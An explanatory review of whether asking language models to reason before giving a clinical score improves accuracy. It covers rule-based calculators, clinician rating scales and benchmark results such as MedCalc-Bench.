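# Chain-of-thought prompting for clinical scores: when reasoning before the score helps and when it does not

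## What does it mean to ask a model for reasoning before a clinical score?

Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives its final answer. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by predicting one small piece at a time. Researchers now give these models clinical notes and ask for a number. They can ask for the number alone, which is called single-step prompting, or for written reasoning and then the number, which is called reason-then-score. Reason-then-score grew out of work on school arithmetic, where it greatly improved accuracy. Clinical scores vary more than arithmetic problems, and the effect of reasoning first depends a good deal on the kind of score.

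### Three kinds of clinical score

A rule-based score is calculated from the patient's data with a published formula or points table. Doctors use the CHA2DS2-VASc score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74, and two points each for an age of 75 or more and for a previous stroke. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Any other total comes from misreading the record or adding wrongly.

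A rating-scale score records a trained rater's judgement against written descriptions of severity. On the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, an interviewer grades ten symptoms from 0 to 6 and adds the grades for a total out of 60. Two competent interviewers can differ by a few points on the same patient, so a model's rating can only be compared with other people's ratings, not with an exact answer.

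Outcome risk is the probability that a patient will have a later event, such as death in hospital. A single patient either dies or survives, so it takes a large group of patients to check whether a stated risk of 20% is accurate.

How to measure success also depends on the kind of score. For scores on a points scale, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the reference score. For scores that lead to a yes-or-no decision, the measures include sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

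For outcome risk, researchers mostly report discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity. Its chance level equals the share of patients who have the outcome, so high values are hard to reach when the outcome is rare. A model can do well on both measures and still be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match the observed frequencies.

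### Four ways to ask, on one patient

An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman, is due for a hernia repair. She has type 2 diabetes, and her HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months) is 10.1%, while many patients aim for about 7%. One tablet a day keeps her blood pressure normal, and she climbs two flights of stairs without stopping.

Before the operation she needs an American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) physical status class, a grade that anaesthetists use. Class 1 is a healthy person, class 2 mild systemic disease, class 3 severe systemic disease, class 4 severe disease that constantly threatens life, class 5 a patient who will probably die without the operation, and class 6 a brain-dead organ donor. The class is a judgement, so it belongs with the rating scales, but the Society publishes examples to guide it, such as well-controlled diabetes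 for class 2 and poorly controlled diabetes for class 3. She is therefore class 3, though a hurried reader who noticed the stairs and the blood pressure might say 2.

| Form | Instruction that follows the record | Order of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | "Give the ASA class, 1 to 6. Write only the number." | class |
| Score-then-explain | "Give the ASA class, 1 to 6, then explain your choice." | class, explanation |
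| Reason-then-score, one reply | "Assess each condition and how well treatment controls it. Then give the ASA class, 1 to 6." | reasoning, class |
| Reason-then-score, two calls | Call 1: "What is the ASA class? Let's think step by step." Call 2: the record and the reasoning from call 1, then "Therefore, the ASA class, 1 to 6, is" | reasoning in call 1, class in call 2 |

The two-call form exists mainly to get a clean answer. Free reasoning may end in "class 2, arguably 3" or put the number in the middle of a paragraph, and either is invalid output for software that needs one digit. The second call sends the reasoning back to the model and restricts its output to the number. This requires two requests per patient instead of one.

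Clinical software often wants the answer in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Here the order of the fields decides which form the prompt takes:

```
{"asa_class": 3, "reasons": "HbA1c 10.1%, so diabetes is poorly controlled"}
{"reasons": "HbA1c 10.1%, so diabetes is poorly controlled", "asa_class": 3}
```

A program that reads these two lines will treat them as the same data, because the order of fields in a JSON object carries no meaning. But the model writes the fields in order, so the upper line is score-then-explain and the lower line is reason-then-score. A developer who reorders the fields may therefore change the prompting method without noticing. Field names also have an effect. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) kept the output structure fixed and changed only the wording of the field names. Accuracy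 on mathematics problems shifted substantially, up for some models and down for others.

### Why the order can matter

Nearly all current language models write from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is a product, which Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, write as

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

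where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each token depends on what precedes it and on nothing that follows.

With single-step prompting, then, the model draws the score from p(score | record). With reason-then-score it first draws a chain of thought from p(reasoning | record), and then draws the score from p(score | record, reasoning). The score now depends on text that the model itself has just produced. Another run may produce another chain and so another score, and the probability of a given score under this form is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

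$$p(\text{score} \mid \text{record}) = \sum_{\text{reasoning}} p(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{record}) \; p(\text{score} \mid \text{record}, \text{reasoning})$$

There are too many possible chains to compute that sum exactly. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, estimated it by sampling many replies and calculating the share that contain a given answer. If seven of ten replies about the hernia patient end in class 3, the sampled frequency of class 3 is 0.7.

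Reasoning first can give the model intermediate results to build on. Once it has written "HbA1c 10.1%, so the diabetes is poorly controlled", the next step is short, because poorly controlled diabetes is a standard example of class 3. Without that reasoning, the model has to get from the raw record to the digit in a single step. The gain should be larger for a CHA2DS2-VASc score, where the model can write a running total instead of doing the whole sum at once.

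Reasoning written before the score can also introduce errors into it. Suppose the chain begins "She takes treatment for diabetes, her blood pressure is normal and she climbs stairs easily, so her disease is mild". A score of 2 is then the natural continuation. The HbA1c is still in the record, but to use it the model has to contradict what it has already written. Score-then-explain has a different weakness, because the model may justify the number it has given, right or wrong. Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, give this as their reason for testing an explanation before the score.

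The argument assumes that a model writes its text from left to right. Diffusion language models can settle later parts of a text before earlier ones, so the order on the page may not match the order in which the model produced it. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests these models with two templates, one that puts the reasoning first and one that forces the answer first.

### Where the forms come from

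Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, written steps and then the answer. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The models did only about as well as with no reasoning when the examples put the steps after the answer, or replaced them with a row of dots to give the model extra tokens to compute over. So for arithmetic, the improvement came from writing out the steps before the answer.

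Wei and colleagues also read chains of thought from Google's LaMDA 137B. Of 50 that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were right apart from a minor slip, such as a calculator error or a missing step, and 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. Models with far fewer than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting. That threshold no longer holds, since models of a few billion parameters now gain from reasoning on some tasks.

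The two-call form comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). The first prompt needs no worked examples, only a cue such as "Let's think step by step". Without examples to copy, the model has no fixed way of ending its answer, so a second prompt gives the model its own reasoning and asks for the answer in the required format.

Liévin and colleagues applied this design to medical questions almost immediately. On multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT scored 46.0% when asked directly and averaged 46.1% over five step-by-step cues. With the cues, its score dropped from 44.0% to 40.4% on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and from 73.2% to 59.9% on questions about research abstracts.

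This two-stage form is still in use. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, had models write a free-form reasoning response and then map it to one letter from A to E. All three models they tested this way did better than when they answered directly. The researchers did not give the reasoning prompt to reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought by themselves, to avoid mixing built-in reasoning with prompted reasoning.

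### Tests of the order in general text scoring

Scoring a clinical rating scale is more like grading an essay or a summary than answering an exam question, because the reference is a human judgement rather than a correct answer. Researchers outside medicine have tested the order of reasoning and score on such tasks several times.

Asking a model for its reasons before its score can change the score. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) asked four OpenAI models to rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), changing only the order of the "score" and "reasons" fields in the JSON instruction. One GPT-4 version's mean score rose from 3.26 with the score first to 5.34 with the reasons first, although it gave similar reasons both times. Scores from both GPT-3.5 versions also rose, while those from a later GPT-4 version barely changed, from 7.69 to 7.54.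 A two-point shift would be alarming in a clinical rating, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so we can't tell which order was more accurate.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) has the same gap. Three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters answered survey items on affordable housing directly, then with an explanation after the choice, and with an explanation before it. When the explanation came first, the models made the same choice as in their direct answers only 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% of the time.

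Where human ratings exist, the case for reasoning first weakens on closer inspection. The largest gap comes from Jia and colleagues, who had Falcon-7B-instruct, a small open model, rate customer dialogues from 1 to 5 and then split the ratings into unsatisfactory and satisfactory. The Spearman (rank) correlation with human ratings was 0.10 with the rating first and 0.23 with the analysis first. With the rating first, the model called practically every dialogue unsatisfactory (sensitivity 1.00, specificity 0.01). With the analysis first, sensitivity was 0.86 and specificity 0.39. F1 for the unsatisfactory class was almost the same in both cases, at 0.74 and 0.75, so F1 should not be trusted on its own when the condition is common.

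However, the analysis-first prompt also listed four aspects to examine, including the user's goal and feedback, and the rating-first prompt did not. Some of the gain may come from that list rather than from the order.

Stahl and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using Mistral 7B to score school essays that human raters had already marked. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

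| Form | Mean kappa over eight essay sets | Essays without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.529 | 1 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.513 | 0 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.533 | 2 |
| Score, then feedback to the student | 0.517 | 1 |
| Feedback to the student, then score | 0.527 | 16 |
| Step-by-step analysis and feedback, then score | 0.533 | 37 |

Reasoning first beat score-then-explain by 0.02 and single-step prompting by 0.004, which is next to nothing. As the right-hand column shows, the longer the model wrote before the score, the more often it failed to give one. Stahl and colleagues excluded those essays from the kappa, but in a clinic each missing score would leave a patient without one.

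Perhaps the most instructive experiment is in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), because it includes all three one-reply forms. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) rate news summaries and chat responses. They averaged 20 sampled ratings for each text and correlated the averages with human ratings. The table gives Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

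| Quality rated | Score only | Score, then explanation | Analysis, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: coherence | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summary: consistency | 0.328 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summary: fluency | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summary: relevance | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
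| Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Much of the improvement between the score-only column and the reasoning-first column already appears in the middle column, where the explanation comes after the score and cannot have influenced it. The instruction did change, and Chiang and Lee suspect that a model told to explain its rating tends to pick one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. Most of the correlations also rose when the prompt simply stopped demanding "score only", even though ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number. They found no significant difference between explaining before the score and explaining after it.

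A clinical study that compares reason-then-score with single-step prompting changes both whether the model reasons before the score and whether it is asked for any explanation at all. The study needs a score-then-explain arm to isolate the effect of reasoning first.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) took an existing grading prompt that asked for an explanation and then a score, reversed the order, and got closer agreement with human annotators. The change also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10, which adds up over hundreds of thousands of judgements. The paper does not report the size of the improvement in agreement where it describes the change, and it used a single open model, OLMo2-32B, as the grader.

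Whether reasoning first helps may depend as much on the model as on the task. In *PRISM-Bench* (2025), models had to find the first wrong step in a worked solution to a visual puzzle. Asking for reasoning first lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL-7B by 20.7 percentage points and raised that of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking by 21.4. The paper suggests that written reasoning helps models without built-in reasoning training and hurts those that already give short, well-judged answers. This explanation fits poorly with the paper's own figures, because the model that gained the most was trained to reason.

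### What the 2025 work on reasoning judges found

By 2025 researchers could also run the comparison by switching a model's built-in reasoning on and off, or by testing a reasoning model against a related model that answers directly. They did so mostly with "judges", models that grade other models' output.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off under the same prompt. The judge had to pick the better of two answers, so chance accuracy was 50%. Turning reasoning on raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on hard chat comparisons and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems, using about 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation. Safety questions were the exception, where accuracy was 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a written rubric and no reasoning.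 Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety judgements being a matter of applying a policy with specific criteria, which also describes many clinical scales. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the hard chat and safety comparisons with or without reasoning.

Reasoning also seems to make LLM judges more consistent, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges normally explained themselves before giving a verdict, and their consistency fell on both easy and hard items when they had to give the verdict alone.

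Scoring an answer on a scale is quite different from picking the better of two, though, and the results on scales are less favorable to reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared model scores with human ratings of summaries and translations. On summaries, DeepSeek V3, which answers directly, had a higher average rank correlation with the human ratings (Kendall's τ of 0.399) than its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 (0.351). R1 was far better at judging whether a summary was consistent with its source (0.565 against 0.331) but far worse at judging fluency (0.157 against 0.356).

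Results from OpenAI's models don't fit the pattern that reasoning helps when there are facts to check and hurts when the judgement is one of overall impression. The reasoning model o3-mini was worse than GPT-4o-mini at consistency (about 0.24 against 0.43) but better at coherence and fluency. On English-to-German translations, o3-mini's correlation rose from 0.471 at low reasoning effort to 0.577 at high effort, against 0.410 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is only the presumed counterpart of o3-mini, so training differences other than reasoning may account for part of that gap.

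## Does reasoning first help when a score follows fixed rules?

Models get more rule-based scores right when they write out their working. These scores look like the best case for reasoning first because they are the closest to the school arithmetic on which Wei and colleagues saw large gains. But much of the improvement comes from steps that a formula sheet and a calculator handle better.

### Three steps, two calculations

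To get a rule-based score from a clinical note, a model has to recall the rule, extract the patient's values and do the arithmetic. A mistake in any of these steps usually makes the score wrong.

A 76-year-old woman weighs 60 kg and has hypertension and diabetes but no other vascular disease. Her serum creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, is 1.5 mg/dL. Her CHA2DS2-VASc score is 5, as in the earlier example, and 2 of those points are for age. A model that gives her only one point for age, which would be right for a woman of 70, gets 4. It can make this mistake even if it adds the points correctly, and 4 looks as plausible as 5.

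The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, in mL/min, and doctors use it to adjust drug doses. With weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL, it is

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}} \times 0.85 \text{ (for women)}$$

For this patient that gives (140 − 76) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) × 0.85 = 30.2 mL/min. A model that leaves out the factor for sex gets 35.6, which is 18% too high.

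Written reasoning should help most with the arithmetic, because the model can write down each intermediate result, such as 3,840, 108 and 35.6 in the Cockcroft-Gault calculation. It can also help with recall, since a model that has written out the criteria can work through them one at a time, but a model that doesn't know the equation's 0.85 multiplier for women can't write it down. Going through the criteria in turn may also turn up a diagnosis buried in a long note, but it won't settle which of two creatinine readings to use.

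### The 2024 benchmark

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of these three steps. It covers 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that many clinicians use. Of these, 36 are equations like Cockcroft-Gault and 19 are points tables like CHA2DS2-VASc. Each of the 1,047 test cases pairs a patient note, about 500 words long on average, with a question and a reference answer. For most equations, an answer within 5% of the reference counts as correct, so any clearance from 28.7 to 31.7 would be correct for our patient. Points totals and dates must match exactly.

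The direct prompt asks for the answer alone. The chain-of-thought prompt asks for JSON with a field for step-by-step thinking before the answer field, so the model reasons and then scores in one reply. The one-shot prompt adds a worked example for the same calculator, which also shows the model the rule. Khandekar and colleagues report accuracy for seven categories of calculator. The following percentages combine those results, weighted by number of cases.

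| Model | Type of score | Direct | Chain of thought | One-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Equations | 23.8 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4 | Points tables | 15.5 | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Equations | 22.3 | 43.9 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Points tables | 18.2 | 20.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Equations | 22.5 | 28.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Points tables | 12.4 | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Equations | 12.1 | 10.3 | 16.9 |
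| Mistral 7B | Points tables | 5.8 | 11.6 | 14.5 |

Reasoning first raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 percentage points on equations and by fewer than 10 on points tables, but the gains varied widely between the categories behind these averages. On physical measurements such as body mass index, where the formula is short and well known, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 71.3%. On severity scores it was 15.0% with or without reasoning. On laboratory equations it rose only from 14.4% to 26.3% with reasoning, then to 51.7% with a worked example. These results fit the idea that reasoning lets a model use a formula it already knows but cannot supply a formula it doesn't know.

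The benchmark has no arm in which the model gives the score first and explains it afterward, so it cannot show that the order itself matters, though the arithmetic results of Wei and colleagues suggest that it does.

### Many of the reference answers were wrong

These 2024 percentages are too low, partly because the models are old and partly because many of the reference answers were probably wrong. Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the values from real notes, had medical professionals check them, and computed the reference answers with scripts. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had a newer model with web search and code recompute every test answer five times without seeing the original. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute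 from the note. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases. The original answers matched theirs in 20% of these cases, and the recomputed answers matched in 74%.

Four frontier models from early 2026, with access to search and code, scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the scripts, including a misspelt variable name that gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it on the Charlson comorbidity index.

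Wrong reference answers lower every prompt's accuracy, so they probably shrink the gap between direct and chain-of-thought prompting rather than create it. Because these answers are corrected between versions, scores from different versions can't be compared. The benchmark's makers posted two corrected versions in November 2025 and began a third, MedCalc-Bench Verified, that December. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) therefore compares methods only within one fixed version. A larger successor, *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025), has more than 700 tasks and an environment for training models on them.

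### Which step goes wrong

Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the wrong answers by the first step that failed. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 got the rule wrong in 35% of all cases, the extraction in 19% and the arithmetic in 8%. With a worked example, those figures became 20%, 13% and 16%. The arithmetic figure rose because more answers reached that step with the right formula, not because the arithmetic got worse. Any arithmetic slips that followed an earlier mistake had not been counted.

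In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty cases and had a language model check the formula, extracted values, calculation and final answer in each reply. A reply passed only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, which means many of its correct answers rested on faulty working.

This marking makes the prompts hard to compare, because direct replies contain no working and could fail only on the final answer, while reasoned replies could also fail on their working. GPT-4o still did far better with reasoning despite the stricter marking, at 43.9% against 14.0% on equations and 43.1% against 24.5% on points tables. Qwen3-14B appeared to get worse with reasoning on points tables, falling from 39.5% to 26.6%. That drop may be real, or it may only reflect the stricter marking, which fails a correct total if the working is wrong.

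Their list of error types includes both slips from the worked examples. Forgetting the 0.85 is their example of a "demographic adjustment failure", and giving one point for an age of 76 would count as a distorted formula. The table below counts errors by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under four set-ups. One answer can contain several errors, and the table omits rounding errors, which were rare.

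| Error | Written reasoning | Code, no formula supplied | Formula supplied, written reasoning | Formula supplied, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Demographic factor missing or misused | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Required value missing | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
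| Clinical finding misjudged | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Code removes most of the arithmetic errors and supplying the formula removes most of the formula errors, but neither reduces the other kind. Neither helps much with wrong values or misjudged findings, such as reading "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as no ascites. A language model sorted the errors into these types and agreed with human experts only about 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the type, so small differences in the table mean little.

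Overall accuracy followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues' system solved 64.7% of cases with both the formula and code, 53.1% when the model did the arithmetic in written reasoning instead of code, and 25.6% without the formula.

Krohn-Grimberghe's experiment is the clearest evidence on recall. With a baseline prompt that already asked for step-by-step thinking, GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 51.9% of the Verified cases. Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt raised accuracy to 81.5%, and also adding a detailed procedure for working through the note raised it to 82.0%. For the related GLM-4.7, tested on a quarter of the cases, the three figures were 36.0%, 85.5% and 84.0%. So once the models had the formula, more detailed reasoning instructions barely changed accuracy.

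Krohn-Grimberghe attributes a loss of about 30 points to missing formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extraction. The split between arithmetic and extraction is uncertain because the arithmetic figure comes from comparing mid-range models with GPT-5.2-Thinking, which presumably also reads notes better. Both GLM models could also run Python, and may have done so without being told to.

### Code instead of written arithmetic

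Reasoning first helps partly because it helps with arithmetic, but code is better for that. Khandekar and colleagues also tried a prompt that forbade GPT-4 to calculate and asked it to write a program instead. Compared with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, this raised accuracy on equations from 45.3% to 59.7%. Accuracy on points tables rose only from 25.0% to 28.9%, as one would expect when the arithmetic is just adding small numbers, such as 2 + 1 + 1 + 1.

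Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, trained small models to write one short script by default. The script states the rule in a comment, fills in the patient's values and prints the result with its unit. An interpreter then runs it, with no second call to the model. The model still writes the script before the score, so this is a form of reasoning first in which the interpreter does the last step.

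Ming and colleagues compared prompting with training for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was 13.1% with a direct prompt, 16.4% with chain of thought, and 27.1% with chain of thought and a worked example. It was 33.4% after training the model to give the answer directly and 54.4% after training it to write code. They copied the three prompting figures from the 2024 benchmark rather than rerunning them, so only the two training results come from the same experiment. In that experiment, training the model to write code instead of answering directly raised accuracy on laboratory equations from 19.3% to 66.3%, but on severity scores only from 10.0% to 15.0%.

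They did not train a version that reasons in prose, which would be the most useful comparison, but Khandekar and colleagues did for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B reached 37.3% when trained to answer directly, 49.2% when trained to explain its steps and then answer, and 57.9% when trained to write code. The training set-ups differed, so the sizes of these differences are only rough, but the order is consistent with written reasoning helping and code helping more.

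Code can also do the arithmetic correctly on the wrong inputs. Ming and colleagues' paper shows a sample script beside a note about a 73-year-old white man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, but the script uses an age of 49, a creatinine of 10.6 and the coefficient for Black patients. As printed, it gives a kidney filtration rate of about 6, not the 49.7 shown next to it. This is probably a mistake made in preparing the paper, but a script with the same mismatch would also run without an error message in a hospital.

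Strong reasoning models may no longer need code for simple sums. Ming and colleagues built a test from synthetic intensive-care records, in which the model lists the readings that meet a threshold and counts them. DeepSeek-R1 got the count right 99.5% of the time and OpenAI's o3 99.1%. They were less accurate at listing the right readings, scoring 85.9% and 90.1% respectively.

### Choosing the rule and finding the values

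Even without arithmetic to do, a model still has to choose the rule and find the values. Choosing the rule is relatively easy when the question names the score. Wang and colleagues searched a library of 785 formulas, and the right one ranked first at least 96% of the time and always in the top two. Choosing between versions of a rule is harder. A model may recall the 2009 form of a kidney equation when the benchmark expects the 2021 form, and Ye and colleagues found that guidelines disagree on how to convert methadone doses into morphine equivalents. A hospital can settle such questions by putting its chosen rule in the prompt.

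The Charlson comorbidity index predicts mortality by adding weighted points for 17 conditions, such as heart failure and diabetes, and most of the work in scoring it is finding the values. *Evaluation of Small and Large Language Models* (Di Maio, Stopper and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the preoperative notes of 101 orthopaedic patients in Milan. Each model marked the 17 conditions as present or absent, and a script applied the weights and added points for age. This method is close to item-then-sum scoring, except that one call covers all the items. The reference was the average of two clinicians' scores.

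| Rater | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.970 | 59.4% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.920 | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.918 | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.825 | 46.5% |
| o1-mini | 0.724 | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 | 42.6% |
| The two clinicians with each other | 0.914 | 67.3% |

Exact agreement understates how well the models did, because the two clinicians differed by one point on about 23% of patients. For those patients the reference falls on a half point, which no whole-number score can match, so a model could reach at most about 77%. GPT-5.2's higher kappa does not show that it scores better than clinicians, because the same two clinicians supplied the reference. o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini gave identical results throughout, which is hard to believe of two different models.

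Di Maio and colleagues did not test the index with and without reasoning. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model, and Phi-4, which answers directly. DeepSeek-R1 did no better, and Phi-4 ran about 45 times faster on the same workstation, but the two models differ in many other ways. On the 29 most complex cases, kappa was 0.665 for Phi-4, 0.396 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.835 for GPT-5.2. The models did not have to add up the score, so the difficulty lies in reading long records.

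Often the difficulty is choosing which date's value to use. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit and 2.0 six days later in the emergency department. GLM-4.7 used the first reading, which gave a Cockcroft-Gault clearance of 61 mL/min instead of 30. The detailed procedure fixed this case by telling the model to build a timeline and use the first emergency or inpatient admission, but it raised GLM-4.6V's score on the whole test by only half a point. When the question gives no date, the physicians who worked with Ye and colleagues could not always settle on one right score.

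## Does reasoning first help when a score is a clinician's judgement?

Reasoning first helps with some judgement scores, mainly when the prompt explains little and the model tends to rate people as more ill than human raters do. When the prompt describes each severity level and gives examples, reasoning first makes little difference to accuracy. The choice of model, or even whether the answers are digits or letters, can matter as much as the reasoning.

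### Two depression scales

The Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) grades ten symptoms from 0 to 6: apparent sadness, reported sadness, inner tension, reduced sleep, reduced appetite, poor concentration, lassitude, inability to feel, pessimistic thoughts and suicidal thoughts. Totals of 7 to 19 out of 60 count as mild depression, 20 to 34 as moderate and 35 or more as severe. The scale describes only the even grades. For reported sadness, grade 2 is a low mood that lifts easily, grade 4 is a pervasive gloom that outside events can still affect, and grade 6 is constant misery. Grades 3 and 5 are for patients who fall in between.

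Suppose a woman tells the interviewer that she feels low most days but cheers up when her grandchildren visit. One rater might give her a 2 because she cheers up, and another a 4 because she is low most days. A model that writes out its reasoning can find both remarks and compare them with the scale's definitions. It still has to weigh the remarks against each other, which raters learn to do more from training and practice than from the wording of the scale.

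The eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) is different because patients fill it in themselves. They rate how often each of eight symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The maximum total is 24, and a score of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. Many studies of language models use the PHQ-8 because of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, a research collection in which adults filled in the questionnaire and then talked to an animated interviewer. A model that reads one of these transcripts has to guess the person's answers, including those about symptoms that never came up in the interview.

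### Agreement between raters sets a ceiling

Since the reference score for a rating scale comes from a person, it contains that person's errors. If those errors are unrelated to the model's, then

$$r(\text{model}, \text{rater}) = r(\text{model}, \text{true severity}) \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

where r is a correlation and reliability is the correlation between two independent raters. With a reliability of 0.70, a model that knew every patient's true severity would still correlate at only about 0.84 with any one rater. No prompt can show a gain beyond that point.

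*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) tested how well the reasoning model o3-mini scored the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which covers 24 symptoms, from interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. On 374 semi-structured interviews in English, the intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) between model and clinician was 0.73. A 1993 study had found 0.70 between human raters, but the two figures may not be comparable. The 0.73 is for averaged ratings, and the equivalent for a single rating is about 0.57. The 1993 study does not state which kind it used. On freer interviews the model's figure was only 0.42, so agreement also depended heavily on what the interviewer had asked.

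*The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a depression trial dataset in which interviewers and reviewers agreed almost perfectly on MADRS totals, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98. However, the reviewers listened to recordings of the same interviews, and two clinicians who each interviewed the patient would probably agree less.

Raters find it hard to agree on whether a model's written reasoning supports the severity it assigns. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) reports a test in which three trained graduate students checked 359 claims from Llama 3.1 70B's explanations of its severity ratings, which were based on interviews. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.42 on whether the patient's words supported a claim and 0.58 on whether the inference was correct. It was 0.04 on whether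 the severity was too high, too low or about right, and the researchers dropped that question. A clinician who reads a model's reasoning may therefore be able to check its evidence but not confirm its severity rating.

### Adding a reasoning instruction to the prompt

The earliest tests on the PHQ-8 were small. In *Enhancing Depression Diagnosis with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Shi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) added "Let's think step by step" to a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's scores moved closer to the participants' own on every item, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers do not report how many interviews they used.

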